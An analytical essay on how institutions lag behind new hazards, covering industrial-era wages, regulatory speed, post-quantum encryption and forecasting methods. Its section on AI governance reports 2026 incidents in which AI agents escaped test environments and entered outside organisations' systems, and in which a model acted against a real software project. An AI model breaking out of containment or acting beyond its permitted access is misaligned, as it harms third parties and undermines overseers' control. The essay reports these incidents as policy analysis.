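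Covid-19 shows how fast institutions can move. Scientists designed a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators in several countries authorised vaccines that December. Governments had paid for factories before the trials ended, and companies ran stages of testing at the same time. Other parts of the response were slower. Early in the outbreak, infections in many places doubled about every three days, so a government that delayed restrictions by two weeks faced roughly 25 times as many cases. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

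### Engels' pause

A technology can also make a country richer for decades before most workers benefit. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named one such period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

| Britain | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

If output per worker rises by 46% and wages by 12%, workers' share of national income falls by nearly a quarter. Allen argues that new machinery increased demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners invested part of those profits, and once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose along with output.

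Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes both the size and the meaning of the gap between growth in output per worker and growth in wages. He calculates that Allen's method should give 39% for the growth in output per worker. He also finds that between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose by 43.9%, while wages rose by 27.1% relative to the prices of what workers bought and by 39.8% relative to the prices of everything the economy produced. The two wage figures differ because Britain made a lot of cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on other things.

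By the second measure, labour's share of income hardly changed. Profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, mostly at the expense of landlords. Other wage estimates are even more optimistic. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages*, used the pay of workers hired by the year and found higher incomes during the Industrial Revolution than estimates based on day wages. Their series rises by 35% between 1780 and 1840.

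Crafts makes a strong case that capitalists did not take a growing share from workers as a whole. But by his figures, workers' purchasing power rose only about 12% in the fifty years to 1820, and workers whom machines replaced did much worse than average. Handloom weavers' weekly earnings fell from 276 pence in 1805 to 75 in 1830, and their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Parliament investigated their distress but never gave them a minimum wage.

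Parliament limited children's work in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819 but appointed no professional inspectors, a mistake much like the American one of 1838. The Factory Act of 1833 provided for four inspectors. Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day in 1847, gave many urban workmen the vote in 1867 and fully legalised trade unions in 1871. If Allen is right about capital, these laws did more for workers' hours, safety and political power than for the recovery in their pay.

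### Why institutions lag

Political scientists have long debated whether institutions change gradually or in bursts. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguish four kinds of gradual change. They expect the kind of change to depend on whether defenders of the old rules can block reform and on how much freedom officials have in applying those rules.

| Kind of change | Can defenders block reform? | Officials' freedom | Example |
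|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement: new rules replace old ones | No | Little | Workmen's compensation replaced the negligence lawsuit |
| Layering: new rules join old ones | Yes | Little | The 1852 boiler inspections left the 1838 system in place for boats without passengers |
| Drift: the rules stay the same while the world changes | Yes | Wide | The drug law of 1906 fell behind new medicines |
| Conversion: officials put old rules to a new use | No | Wide | The FDA used a labelling rule to seize a poison |

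Drift is another name for institutional lag. It suits people who profit from the old rules, because they only need to prevent a vote. The scheme describes these cases better than it predicts them. For example, American courts blocked several early compensation laws, but displacement happened anyway.

Theories of critical junctures put more weight on crises. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen (2007) define a critical juncture as a fairly short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to have lasting effects. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fit this definition well, since each time a disaster led Congress to pass a stalled bill. But disasters often change little. Congress dropped a steamboat bill after an explosion killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, and the *Helen McGregor* explosion led to research but no regulation. Historians who call a moment critical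 only after a law has passed leave out such cases, so they will always find that critical moments produce laws.

Vested interests explain some of the difference. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with much at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. A few companies that produced lead could therefore delay regulation even though millions of people breathed exhaust. But businesses do not always cause delay. DuPont came to support a treaty, and western steamboat owners wanted the government to pay for inspections and license engineers, which would save them money.

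### What a delay costs

The harm that a lag allows depends on how fast the hazard grows. If a hazard doubles every D years and the remedy takes L years, it grows by a factor of

2<sup>L/D</sup>

With the 13 years that governments took over ozone, the results are:

| Doubling time (D) | Growth over 13 years |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.5 times |
| 5 years | 6 times |
| 2 years | 91 times |
| 1 year | 8,192 times |

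A hazard grows fourfold in two doubling times. A government that wants to stop it from growing more than that has 20 years to act if the hazard doubles every ten years, but only two years if it doubles every year.

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that nobody reduces the danger before the remedy arrives, and that the remedy works immediately. None of these assumptions held exactly in the historical cases. Travel on the western rivers grew about 19-fold between 1825–29 and 1848–52, but deaths from explosions grew only tenfold because boats became safer. The formula fails completely for Covid-19, since eleven months at one doubling every three days would be about 110 doublings, and 33 are enough to exceed the number of people alive. The formula can also understate harm, as with CFCs, which kept destroying ozone after factories stopped making them.

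A further assumption is that L does not depend on D. If governments act only after visible harm passes some threshold, a faster hazard will reach that threshold sooner, and the delay that matters is the time from then until the remedy. In the sulfanilamide case, this was about eight months. A hazard that doubled every year would grow by 60% in that time, while one that doubled every month would grow 256-fold. Waiting for the threshold also requires that the harm at that point be small enough to recover from.

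Remedies have generally come faster when people could see the harm and trace it to a cause. Sulfanilamide killed patients within weeks, and one label identified the product. Lead did its damage over years, and the harm was hard to trace. CFCs were easier to deal with because they had few producers and cheap substitutes. Climate change has been much harder to address without those advantages. Steamboat accidents on the Mississippi were easy to see, but remedies were still slow because the boats had many owners and Congress at first did not know what a useful inspection would involve.

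Most of these remedies came after a disaster. Ozone is the best partial exception, because governments agreed to cut CFCs before anyone could count the victims, but scientists had already measured severe damage. In every completed case, people survived the first failures and could write the rules. Preparation made their response much faster. In 1938 and again in 1962, Congress could act within months because reformers had already spent years drafting a bill that it had been unwilling to pass.

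## Is AI being handled by stretching old institutions or by building new ones?

After the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937, Congress strengthened an existing agency rather than creating a new one. Sixty years later, American lawyers argued about whether the internet needed even that much change. Governments now face a similar choice over AI.

### The law of the horse

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), a talk to a conference on internet law, the American federal judge Frank Easterbrook argued that the subject made no more sense than a law of the horse. Many court cases involve people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a student who read every kicking case would still not understand the law of injuries. Easterbrook said that lawyers knew little about computers and that what they knew would soon be out of date. They had not even settled how much of a journal a researcher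 could photocopy. He therefore advised lawmakers to "keep doing what you have been doing", with three exceptions. They should make rules clearer, create property rights where none existed, as in website addresses, and agree on technical standards that would let computers negotiate the terms of copying.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who was in the audience, replied three years later in *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999). He argued that four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, market prices and architecture, meaning the way the world is built. On a computer network, the architecture is the software, or "code". A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children works fairly well in a shop. A website in the 1990s could not tell, and the Supreme Court struck down a similar ban for the internet in 1997, partly because checking ages was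 so costly. Lessig concluded that governments could still act, because programmers had chosen the design and governments could press them to change it.

Easterbrook was right that existing law could handle many internet disputes. In 2001, judges used an existing copyright doctrine against the music-sharing service Napster. But he predicted that China would have to follow "the international consensus" if it wanted access to the network. China's government instead built filters into its part of the internet, the kind of control through code that Lessig described. Age checks also became cheaper, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to use them. Ekstrand (2020), looking back at Lessig's article, concluded that "Cyberlaw taught us everything, actually." That is too generous, since ordinary fraud and contract law handled many of the disputes, but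 Lessig explained better than Easterbrook why the same rule can fail in one decade and succeed in another.

Lawyers still often argue about whether a technology is exceptional. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard describe one camp that infers a need for new law from a technology's novelty, and another that sees nothing exceptional and concludes that old law is enough. In *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that regulators should instead ask how, when and why people's use of AI changes what happens in society, whichever program or field of law is involved. A swindler who imitates a voice with AI is still committing fraud, so the old law fits. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers without being told to is a harder case, because American law on computer break-ins punishes people who enter a system intentionally.

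### Old law in the courts

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

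Such a claim fits consumer law because a state does not need a theory of AI to show that a company misdescribed its product. Courts are stretching other old doctrines too. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for that purpose. The next month, a judge in California ruled that fair use allowed Anthropic to train its models on books it had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Easterbrook had called fair use hopelessly unclear in 1996, and its results were still hard to predict.

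Lawsuits work best when someone can identify the victim, the cause and a defendant able to pay. The chatbot cases may meet all three conditions. The damages from a disaster that killed thousands of people would probably exceed what any AI company could pay. Steamboat owners without money were immune from liability in practice for the same reason. A verdict would also come too late to prevent the disaster.

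### New powers for governments

The European Union has gone furthest in giving an existing body new powers. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers later had to add most of the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. It can now demand information and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

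The AI Office's first serious test had already begun in the summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. Both companies disclosed what had happened and voluntarily gave the office documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

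| Who could act | What they could do | How fast they acted |
|---|---|---|
| The companies | Stop the tests and tell the public | Disclosures began in July |
| The AI Office | Demand documents and, later, impose fines | Formal requests by October, about two months after it gained its powers |
| The European Commission | Open formal proceedings | Not before December, some five months after the first disclosure |

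The AI Office got its powers in August and was asking formal questions by October, which is quick by historical standards. It was still slow compared with the companies, which both released stronger models in November. The office also depended on companies to admit what had happened. If a company had kept quiet, a regulator might have learned of the break-in only from a victim.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these cases. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers think the exemption covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. An agent inside a real company's network is plainly operating outside the laboratory, but lawmakers probably never imagined that a test would end there.

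China's rules have a similar gap. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI applies only to services offered to the public, though it took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, far faster than the European law. In November 2026 the country's planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Those standards could cover the period before release.

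In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. It defines these incidents mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it might not cover an escape that hurt nobody. President Trump announced a federal task force on AI in October 2026, but told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

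In 2023 Britain created a new public body to test AI, now called the AI Security Institute. It has recruited the kind of technical experts that most regulators lack. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest simulated company network. The institute can publish such warnings, but the government gave it no legal power to stop a release. Its tests can also go wrong. In October it reported that a model had acted against a real software project during a test in July, although the institute found no resulting harm.

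### Inspectors by invitation

AI companies have also made their own arrangements with outside organizations. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the evaluator METR had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

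Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The two have similar access, but the evaluators lack the examiners' authority. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order a bank to change its behaviour, while METR's staff have access because Anthropic agreed to it. Private inspection can still lead to public rules. American insurers began inspecting factory boilers in the 1860s, an engineers' society published a boiler code in 1915, and states later wrote that code into law.

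In August 2026, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its own training. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

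No legislature could act that quickly, and the pauses show that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay. But OpenAI decided what counted as a reason to stop and when it was safe to start again, and its rivals had no duty to wait. An eleven-day pause does little harm to a company's competitive position, so it tests the company's restraint much less than a year-long pause would.

### Preparing before the emergency

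Unlike most remedies for earlier hazards, the replacement of the internet's encryption began before any disaster.

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret. It relies on mathematical operations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could reverse the main operations of this kind. Nobody had built one, but anyone could record encrypted messages and decrypt them if one became available.

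That made the deadline earlier than it seemed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explained in its *Request for Comments on Post-Quantum Cryptography Requirements and Evaluation Criteria* (2016) that the world had to switch well before such a machine existed, so that old messages would no longer be sensitive when somebody could read them. If people stop using the old encryption in year M, and their messages must stay secret for S years, it has to resist attack until

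M + S

The US government originally planned to finish switching from the old encryption by 2035. A secret encrypted that year and sensitive for ten years would have been safe only if the old encryption lasted until 2045. A 2026 executive order moved the deadline up to 2030, so the old encryption has to last only until 2040.

According to a timeline by its mathematician Lily Chen, NIST began its post-quantum cryptography project in 2012 and issued a formal call for new methods in December 2016. In *NIST is Continuing to Work on Post-Quantum-Computing Cryptography Standards*, a 2016 post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier praised NIST for acting "when there is no emergency". NIST did not need a new statute, because laws of 1996 and 2002 already let the government set such standards. Experts assessed 82 methods from 25 countries and tried to break them in public.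 In 2022 researchers broke one promising candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST issued three final standards in August 2024, about when it had planned to (NIST, 2024). One of them, intended as a backup, uses different mathematics from the other two.

The standards soon proved useful against a threat NIST had not been planning for. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they say they told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

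Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up the same switch (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight large technology companies backed the government's advice in a statement published by Anthropic (2026, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*). Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

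Early preparation made a large difference here. If the same weaknesses had been discovered in 2017, officials would have had to choose among barely tested replacements, including one that an ordinary computer could break. The case is good evidence that an existing body with ordinary powers can prepare for a danger years ahead. But it was unusually easy, because Shor's proof showed exactly what would fail, and no powerful industry profited from the old encryption as lead producers had from leaded petrol.

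Luck helped too. NIST prepared for quantum computers, and its standards help against the AI discoveries because they use different mathematics. AI has already started to weaken that mathematics as well. On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the type of problem behind two of the standards. For a problem of size n, the number of steps grows roughly as

n<sup>O(log n)</sup>

That is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected, so making these systems larger would add less security than they thought. At the sizes people use, however, the attack requires far too much computation to be practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, says that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's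 lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the attack does not break the standards. CIRG recommends continuing the switch, combining methods that use different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace any one method quickly.

The switch is far from finished. Hospitals, utilities and other organisations with small budgets have to find their old encryption before they can replace it, and some equipment cannot be updated. The timing also depended on two companies choosing to tell the government what they had found. As they said in their statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Another government that made the same discovery would have good reason to keep it secret.

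### A permanent task or a decisive period

The AI researcher Stephen Casper argued in 2025 that staying safe from AI is a never-ending task that depends more on institutions than on technical solutions. Many researchers work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to serve its operators' intentions. Casper thinks alignment would be enough only if AI caused no disaster through its combined effects on society and the people who controlled it were reliably responsible and well-meaning. He doubts both conditions would hold, because powerful technologies have usually spread, and some of the people who get them will be reckless or malicious.

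Casper mainly compares AI to nuclear weapons. Engineers have largely solved the technical problem with these weapons, since warheads detonate when their owners want them to and almost never otherwise. The remaining danger comes from governments. Casper therefore wants AI safety researchers to prioritize expert staff in government, transparency and accountability for companies, and preparation for disasters.

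Other researchers reply that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison because they cannot think. They argue that AI far more capable than people could help solve the coordination problems that today's governments cannot, provided people learn to control it, and that no institution will matter if they fail. On this view, the challenge lasts a few decades at most, while humanity hands over many decisions to more capable successors, and much of the work is technical. Some critics add that weak compliance is no reason to stop improving safety methods, since the world is better off for having invented secure laboratories even though dangerous viruses are sometimes studied with inadequate precautions.

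The critics are right that alignment is necessary, and the incidents of 2026 support them. Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to a faulty test setup, but it also judged that its models had behaved recklessly. The critics are less convincing about coordination. Greater intelligence can help rivals find a bargain, but two countries cannot both be first, and each government may use its AI to outwit the other. Even if there is only one decisive period, somebody has to decide who controls the systems during it and who can stop them. Governments would need to settle these institutional questions before the period began.

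### An international agency

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI proposed that an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency should inspect the most powerful AI projects. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues distinguished four jobs that international institutions could do: building scientific agreement about risks, setting standards and checking compliance, widening access to the technology, and running joint safety research.

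An AI inspectorate would need something to count, as nuclear inspectors count uranium. Advanced AI chips are the best counterpart, since few companies can make them and the large data centres that house them are hard to hide. The EU already uses computing power as a threshold, presuming that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

A threshold based on training computing power becomes less useful as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. After four years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with one sixty-fourth of the computing power. An agency enforcing the threshold would have to keep lowering it and inspecting more sites. It would also struggle to find stolen copies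 of a finished model.

Secrecy and distrust are further obstacles, as they were for the Baruch Plan. Inspectors who could verify what a laboratory was training might also learn how to copy it. A strong agency could also give whoever controlled it enormous power over the technology. Governments have so far agreed to much less. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly discussion among governments, but gave neither the power to inspect laboratories.

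A scientific panel is still worth having, since the ozone treaty depended on shared measurements. An agency with inspection powers looks realistic only if the United States and China both want it. Until then, national regulators could agree on smaller measures, such as reporting serious incidents to one another within days.

### Signs of coping and of failing

Several developments over the next few years should show which way things are going.

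| What to watch | Institutions are coping if | They are failing if |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes during testing | Outside bodies can check containment, and escapes become rarer as models improve | Similar break-ins recur, and regulators still hear of them only from companies |
| The European cases | The Commission reaches a decision, or lawmakers settle whether the Act covers testing | Courts put testing out of reach and the gap stays open for years |
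| Embedded evaluators | They publish a damaging finding, and the company acts on it and keeps them | The company narrows their access after criticism |
| Training pauses | An outside body can order one or must approve the restart | Companies drop the practice when a rival pulls ahead |
| Encryption | Critical systems switch before anyone exploits the weaknesses | An attack comes first |

Response time is the easiest of these to measure. If regulators issue binding instructions within weeks of the next serious incident, they will have learned from the summer of 2026. They will be falling further behind, even as their formal powers grow, if they again need months to open a case while companies release new models.

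## How much can the past tell us about an unprecedented case?

People who predict whether regulators will keep up with AI usually reason from earlier cases, such as boilers, medicines or nuclear weapons. This doesn't persuade people who think AI is unlike any of them. Psychologists distinguish the inside view, in which a forecaster studies the case at hand and imagines how it will unfold, from the outside view, in which the forecaster sets most of the details aside and looks at how similar cases turned out. Forecasters call these similar cases a reference class.

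The outside view often does better on familiar tasks. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline. They would have predicted better by repeating that answer and ignoring the details of the new essay. Yudkowsky accepts this result but objects when people use the outside view to end arguments about harder questions.

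### The debate of 2008

In November 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about method on a blog they shared, in an exchange that includes their *Friendliness Factors*. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and would matter enormously. They differed most over whether a single AI written by programmers would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

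Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum that year, had argued that economists often make insightful forecasts about unprecedented situations. Things that differ in most ways can still be alike in the way that matters. Someone working out how hard a hammer is to carry needs to know its volume and mass, but not its colour. Hanson thought that farming, industry and AI were alike in the way that mattered for growth, because each opened a faster way for the economy to expand. Over decades, thousands of researchers had tested the economists' ideas about growth, whereas Yudkowsky relied on ideas he had largely worked out himself.

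Yudkowsky replied that a trend lasts only as long as its causes do. Computer chips improved at a steady rate for decades while human engineers designed them. If minds that ran a million times as fast took over the work, progress ought to speed up. He would not say by how much, because he thought this kind of reasoning could support only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments were very one-sided. He compared self-improving AI to the first molecule that copied itself. Nothing like life had existed before, so nobody could have predicted it from earlier events, but someone who understood atoms might have worked out that it was possible.

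Yudkowsky's best argument is that two people who choose different reference classes cannot settle their dispute by citing past cases, because they disagree about which cases count. In his imaginary dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato reasons that waking follows sleep, so life must follow death. His opponent answers that life might instead resemble a candle, which burns out and does not relight. If they argued about causes, they could at least look for evidence. Yudkowsky fairly gives the last word to Plato, who replies that two people who argue about causes may only end up agreeing on something foolish.

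One answer to the claim that AI belongs to no reference class is to look at everyone who has predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it, as Hanson (2005) proposed in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. That group would include Henry Adams, whose forecast of nearly infinite progress by 2025 failed. It would arguably also include the physicists who warned in 1939 that a single bomb might destroy a whole port. Without a full list, nobody knows how often people in this group are right.

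Events since 2008 have contradicted some of both men's predictions. Hanson guessed that software copies of human brains would come first, and accepted the view of older researchers that directly programmed AI was many decades away. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI by hand. Companies instead trained enormous networks on data, and within 18 years AI systems were making major mathematical discoveries. Hanson was closer to right about how suddenly AI would advance, since progress so far has come in many steps from several competing companies. But Yudkowsky's forecast was about an AI that puts much of its effort into improving itself, and that process has barely begun.

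### Counting by years or by doublings

The choice of reference class can change an estimate by a factor of thousands. Hanson's 2000 paper describes two transitions between growth modes, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. A forecaster can calculate how often such transitions have happened per year or per doubling of the economy.

Counting by years, the rate is two transitions in about two million years, or one per million years. At that rate, the chance of another transition in the 74 years from the end of 2026 to 2100 is about 0.007%.

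By doublings, the record looks very different. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting, 7.6 times under farming and at least 9.2 times under industry by 2000. That makes two transitions in 25.7 doublings. At 3% growth, output doubles about every 23 years, which leaves 3.2 doublings before 2100. If every doubling carries the same risk, the chance of at least one transition is

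1 − e<sup>−3.2 × 2/25.7</sup> ≈ 22%

| What the forecaster counts | Past transitions | Still to come by 2100 | Chance of a transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 2 million BC | 2 in about 2 million | 74 | 0.007% |
| Years since farming took over | 1 in about 6,900 | 74 | 1% |
| Doublings, at 3% growth | 2 in 25.7 | 3.2 | 22% |
| Doublings, one every 15 years | 2 in 25.7 | 4.9 | 32% |

The highest estimate is more than 4,000 times the lowest, even though none of them uses any facts about AI. Counting by doublings makes more sense, because a few hundred thousand foragers made far fewer discoveries in a year than eight billion people do now. Hanson himself suggests that the number of chances to find a new growth mode may rise with the size of the economy. But that is a claim about causes, so a forecaster needs some inside view to choose a reference class, as Yudkowsky said in the debate.

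Two transitions are also a very small sample. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz worries that people call them "phase shifts" to persuade themselves that the transitions follow a law. Ege Erdil, another forecaster, replied that every forecast needs some model, including the forecast that growth will continue at its present rate. Both points are fair. With only two events, a standard 95% range for the underlying rate puts the chance of a transition by 2100 between 3% and 59%.

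Hanson's forecasts assume that each growth mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, so a change becomes more likely as a mode ages. Econlib (2004) quotes his conclusion that a new mode should arise within about seventy years. An abstract of Hanson's growth paper says more cautiously that the data "weakly suggests" such a change, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

The students' essays are a poor guide to forecasts of this kind, because students write many essays and soon find out when they finished each one. In the online discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, David Roodman defended the outside view by citing evidence from psychologists that it reduces ignorance about the future, but he added "at least, the immediate future".

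### The hinge of history

William MacAskill's "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?" (2020) uses a much larger reference class, everyone who will ever live. The philosopher Derek Parfit had written that people today live at the hinge of history. MacAskill asked whether this is the most influential time of all, meaning the time when someone who cares about the long-term future could do the most good by spending a given amount of money or effort directly.

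Suppose humanity lasts a million years, or ten thousand centuries. Before we look at any evidence, the chance that this century is the most influential one is 1 in 10,000. Evidence a thousand times more likely to appear in the most influential century than in any other would raise that chance to only about 9%.

MacAskill doubted that the evidence is nearly that strong. It consists mostly of informal arguments, such as the claim that AI might fix one set of values in place forever, and people readily believe that their own time is special. A mistake in the argument is therefore more likely than the coincidence of living at such an unusual time. He also pointed out that knowledge keeps improving. A well-meaning person in 1600 would have had little idea how to help people in the distant future. People in 2200 will presumably know more about it than anyone does today, so they might make better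 use of the same money.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the centuries should not all start with an equal chance. Humanity can go extinct only once, and nobody born after a permanent decision can change it, so early centuries deserve more weight. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace illustrates the idea. If something has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is

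1/(n + 2)

This gives roughly 1 in 3,000 if we count the 3,000 or so centuries of *Homo sapiens*, and roughly 1 in 100 if we count only the 100 or so since farming began.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, replied in 2021 that widely accepted facts already make the present extraordinary. Growth of 2% a year cannot last another ten thousand years, so people today live in a brief burst of change. If humans ever settle the galaxy, everyone alive now will have been among the very first of an enormous population. Someone who accepts this has already accepted most of the coincidence that troubled MacAskill. If the burst lasts at most 100 centuries and includes the most influential century, there is at least a 1 in 100 chance that ours is the most influential.

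Ord and Karnofsky make a good case that 1 in 10,000 is too low a starting point. They do not show that this century is the most influential in history, and Karnofsky's reply works only if the decisive period comes while growth is fast. MacAskill's argument is about how this century's influence ranks against that of others. It does not show that this century is safe, since even the tenth most influential century in history could be extremely dangerous.

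### Growing up outside history

Most people judge what is normal from a much smaller reference class, their own lifetimes. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nearly all living Americans have known only American dominance and relative physical safety, without truly radical technological change. He described this as a bubble "outside of history" and saw the upheaval he expected from AI as a return to the norm.

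Whether that is right depends on which norm he means. War and conquest were common through most of recorded history, and many older people in China or Vietnam grew up with both. But rapid technological change was not the norm before the past two centuries.

Cowen then argued that prediction is futile. When printing began, nobody foresaw the scientific revolution or the religious wars that he partly attributes to it. He concluded that every specific story about AI, including extinction, is unlikely, and recommended "radical agnosticism". He still wanted to go ahead with AI, because he thought that the quiet period was ending anyway and that AI offered large benefits and might prolong American dominance. He also supported AI safety work and had funded some of it.

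Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, replied that he would not board a plane if nobody knew whether it could land, and that if everyone had to fly eventually, he would work on safer planes first. The blogger Scott Alexander called Cowen's reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy". Simple arithmetic supports them. If there are ten possible outcomes, each with a 10% chance, and four of them are catastrophes, the chance of catastrophe is 40%, even though each outcome is unlikely.

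Mowshowitz added that broad predictions can succeed where detailed ones fail. Early in the Industrial Revolution, someone could have predicted, without foreseeing any particular machine, that industrial countries would dominate the others. He said the claim that far more capable minds would take control of the future was the same kind of prediction.

His reply shows that ignorance does not imply low risk, but it does not show that the risk is high. He argues in part that most possible arrangements of the world contain little that people value. But developers do not pick an AI at random from all possible ones, and the count of possible outcomes depends on how one divides them, much as the count of transitions depended on the choice between years and doublings.

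### Analogies that console

In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) criticizes the comparisons that people choose. Commentators liken the present to the rise of fascism, the nuclear arms race or the Cold War. These stories all ended tolerably, since fascism lost, governments managed the arms race and the West won the Cold War. The comparisons can therefore comfort an audience even when nobody mentions the ending. Tooze notes that people talk more readily about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, than about Hiroshima.

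Tooze denies that the AI race is a repeat of the Manhattan Project. Private fortunes, junk bonds and elaborate financing pay for AI, and he repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash. A government that halted AI development, by contrast, might set off a financial crisis. But Tooze found this difference by comparing the two cases. AI's financing also has precedents, such as Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, which ruined many investors and left a working railway network. He argues convincingly against relying on one favourite analogy, but less so against using history at all.

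Historians have become more willing to draw on the past for present purposes. *Out of Business?* (Steinmetz-Jenkins, 2026) describes a complete reversal in the profession since 2002. That year Lynn Hunt, then president of the American Historical Association, warned colleagues against reading the past through present concerns, and few objected. When a later president, James Sweet, repeated the warning in 2022, the protests were so fierce that he apologised within days. Graham Allison and Niall Ferguson had already made a practical case for using history in 2016, proposing that American presidents appoint a council of historians. Officials use analogies whether or not anyone checks them, so expert advice could at least improve their choice of analogies.

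Poorly chosen historical analogies are easy to find. HistoryExtra's *Does history really repeat itself?* (2026) describes how a Kentish newspaper in 1990 presented protests against Margaret Thatcher's poll tax as a re-enactment of the Peasants' Revolt of 1381. Both movements opposed a poll tax and brought violence to London. But the king's government crushed the revolt and executed its leaders, while the 1990 protests helped end both the tax and Thatcher's time in office.

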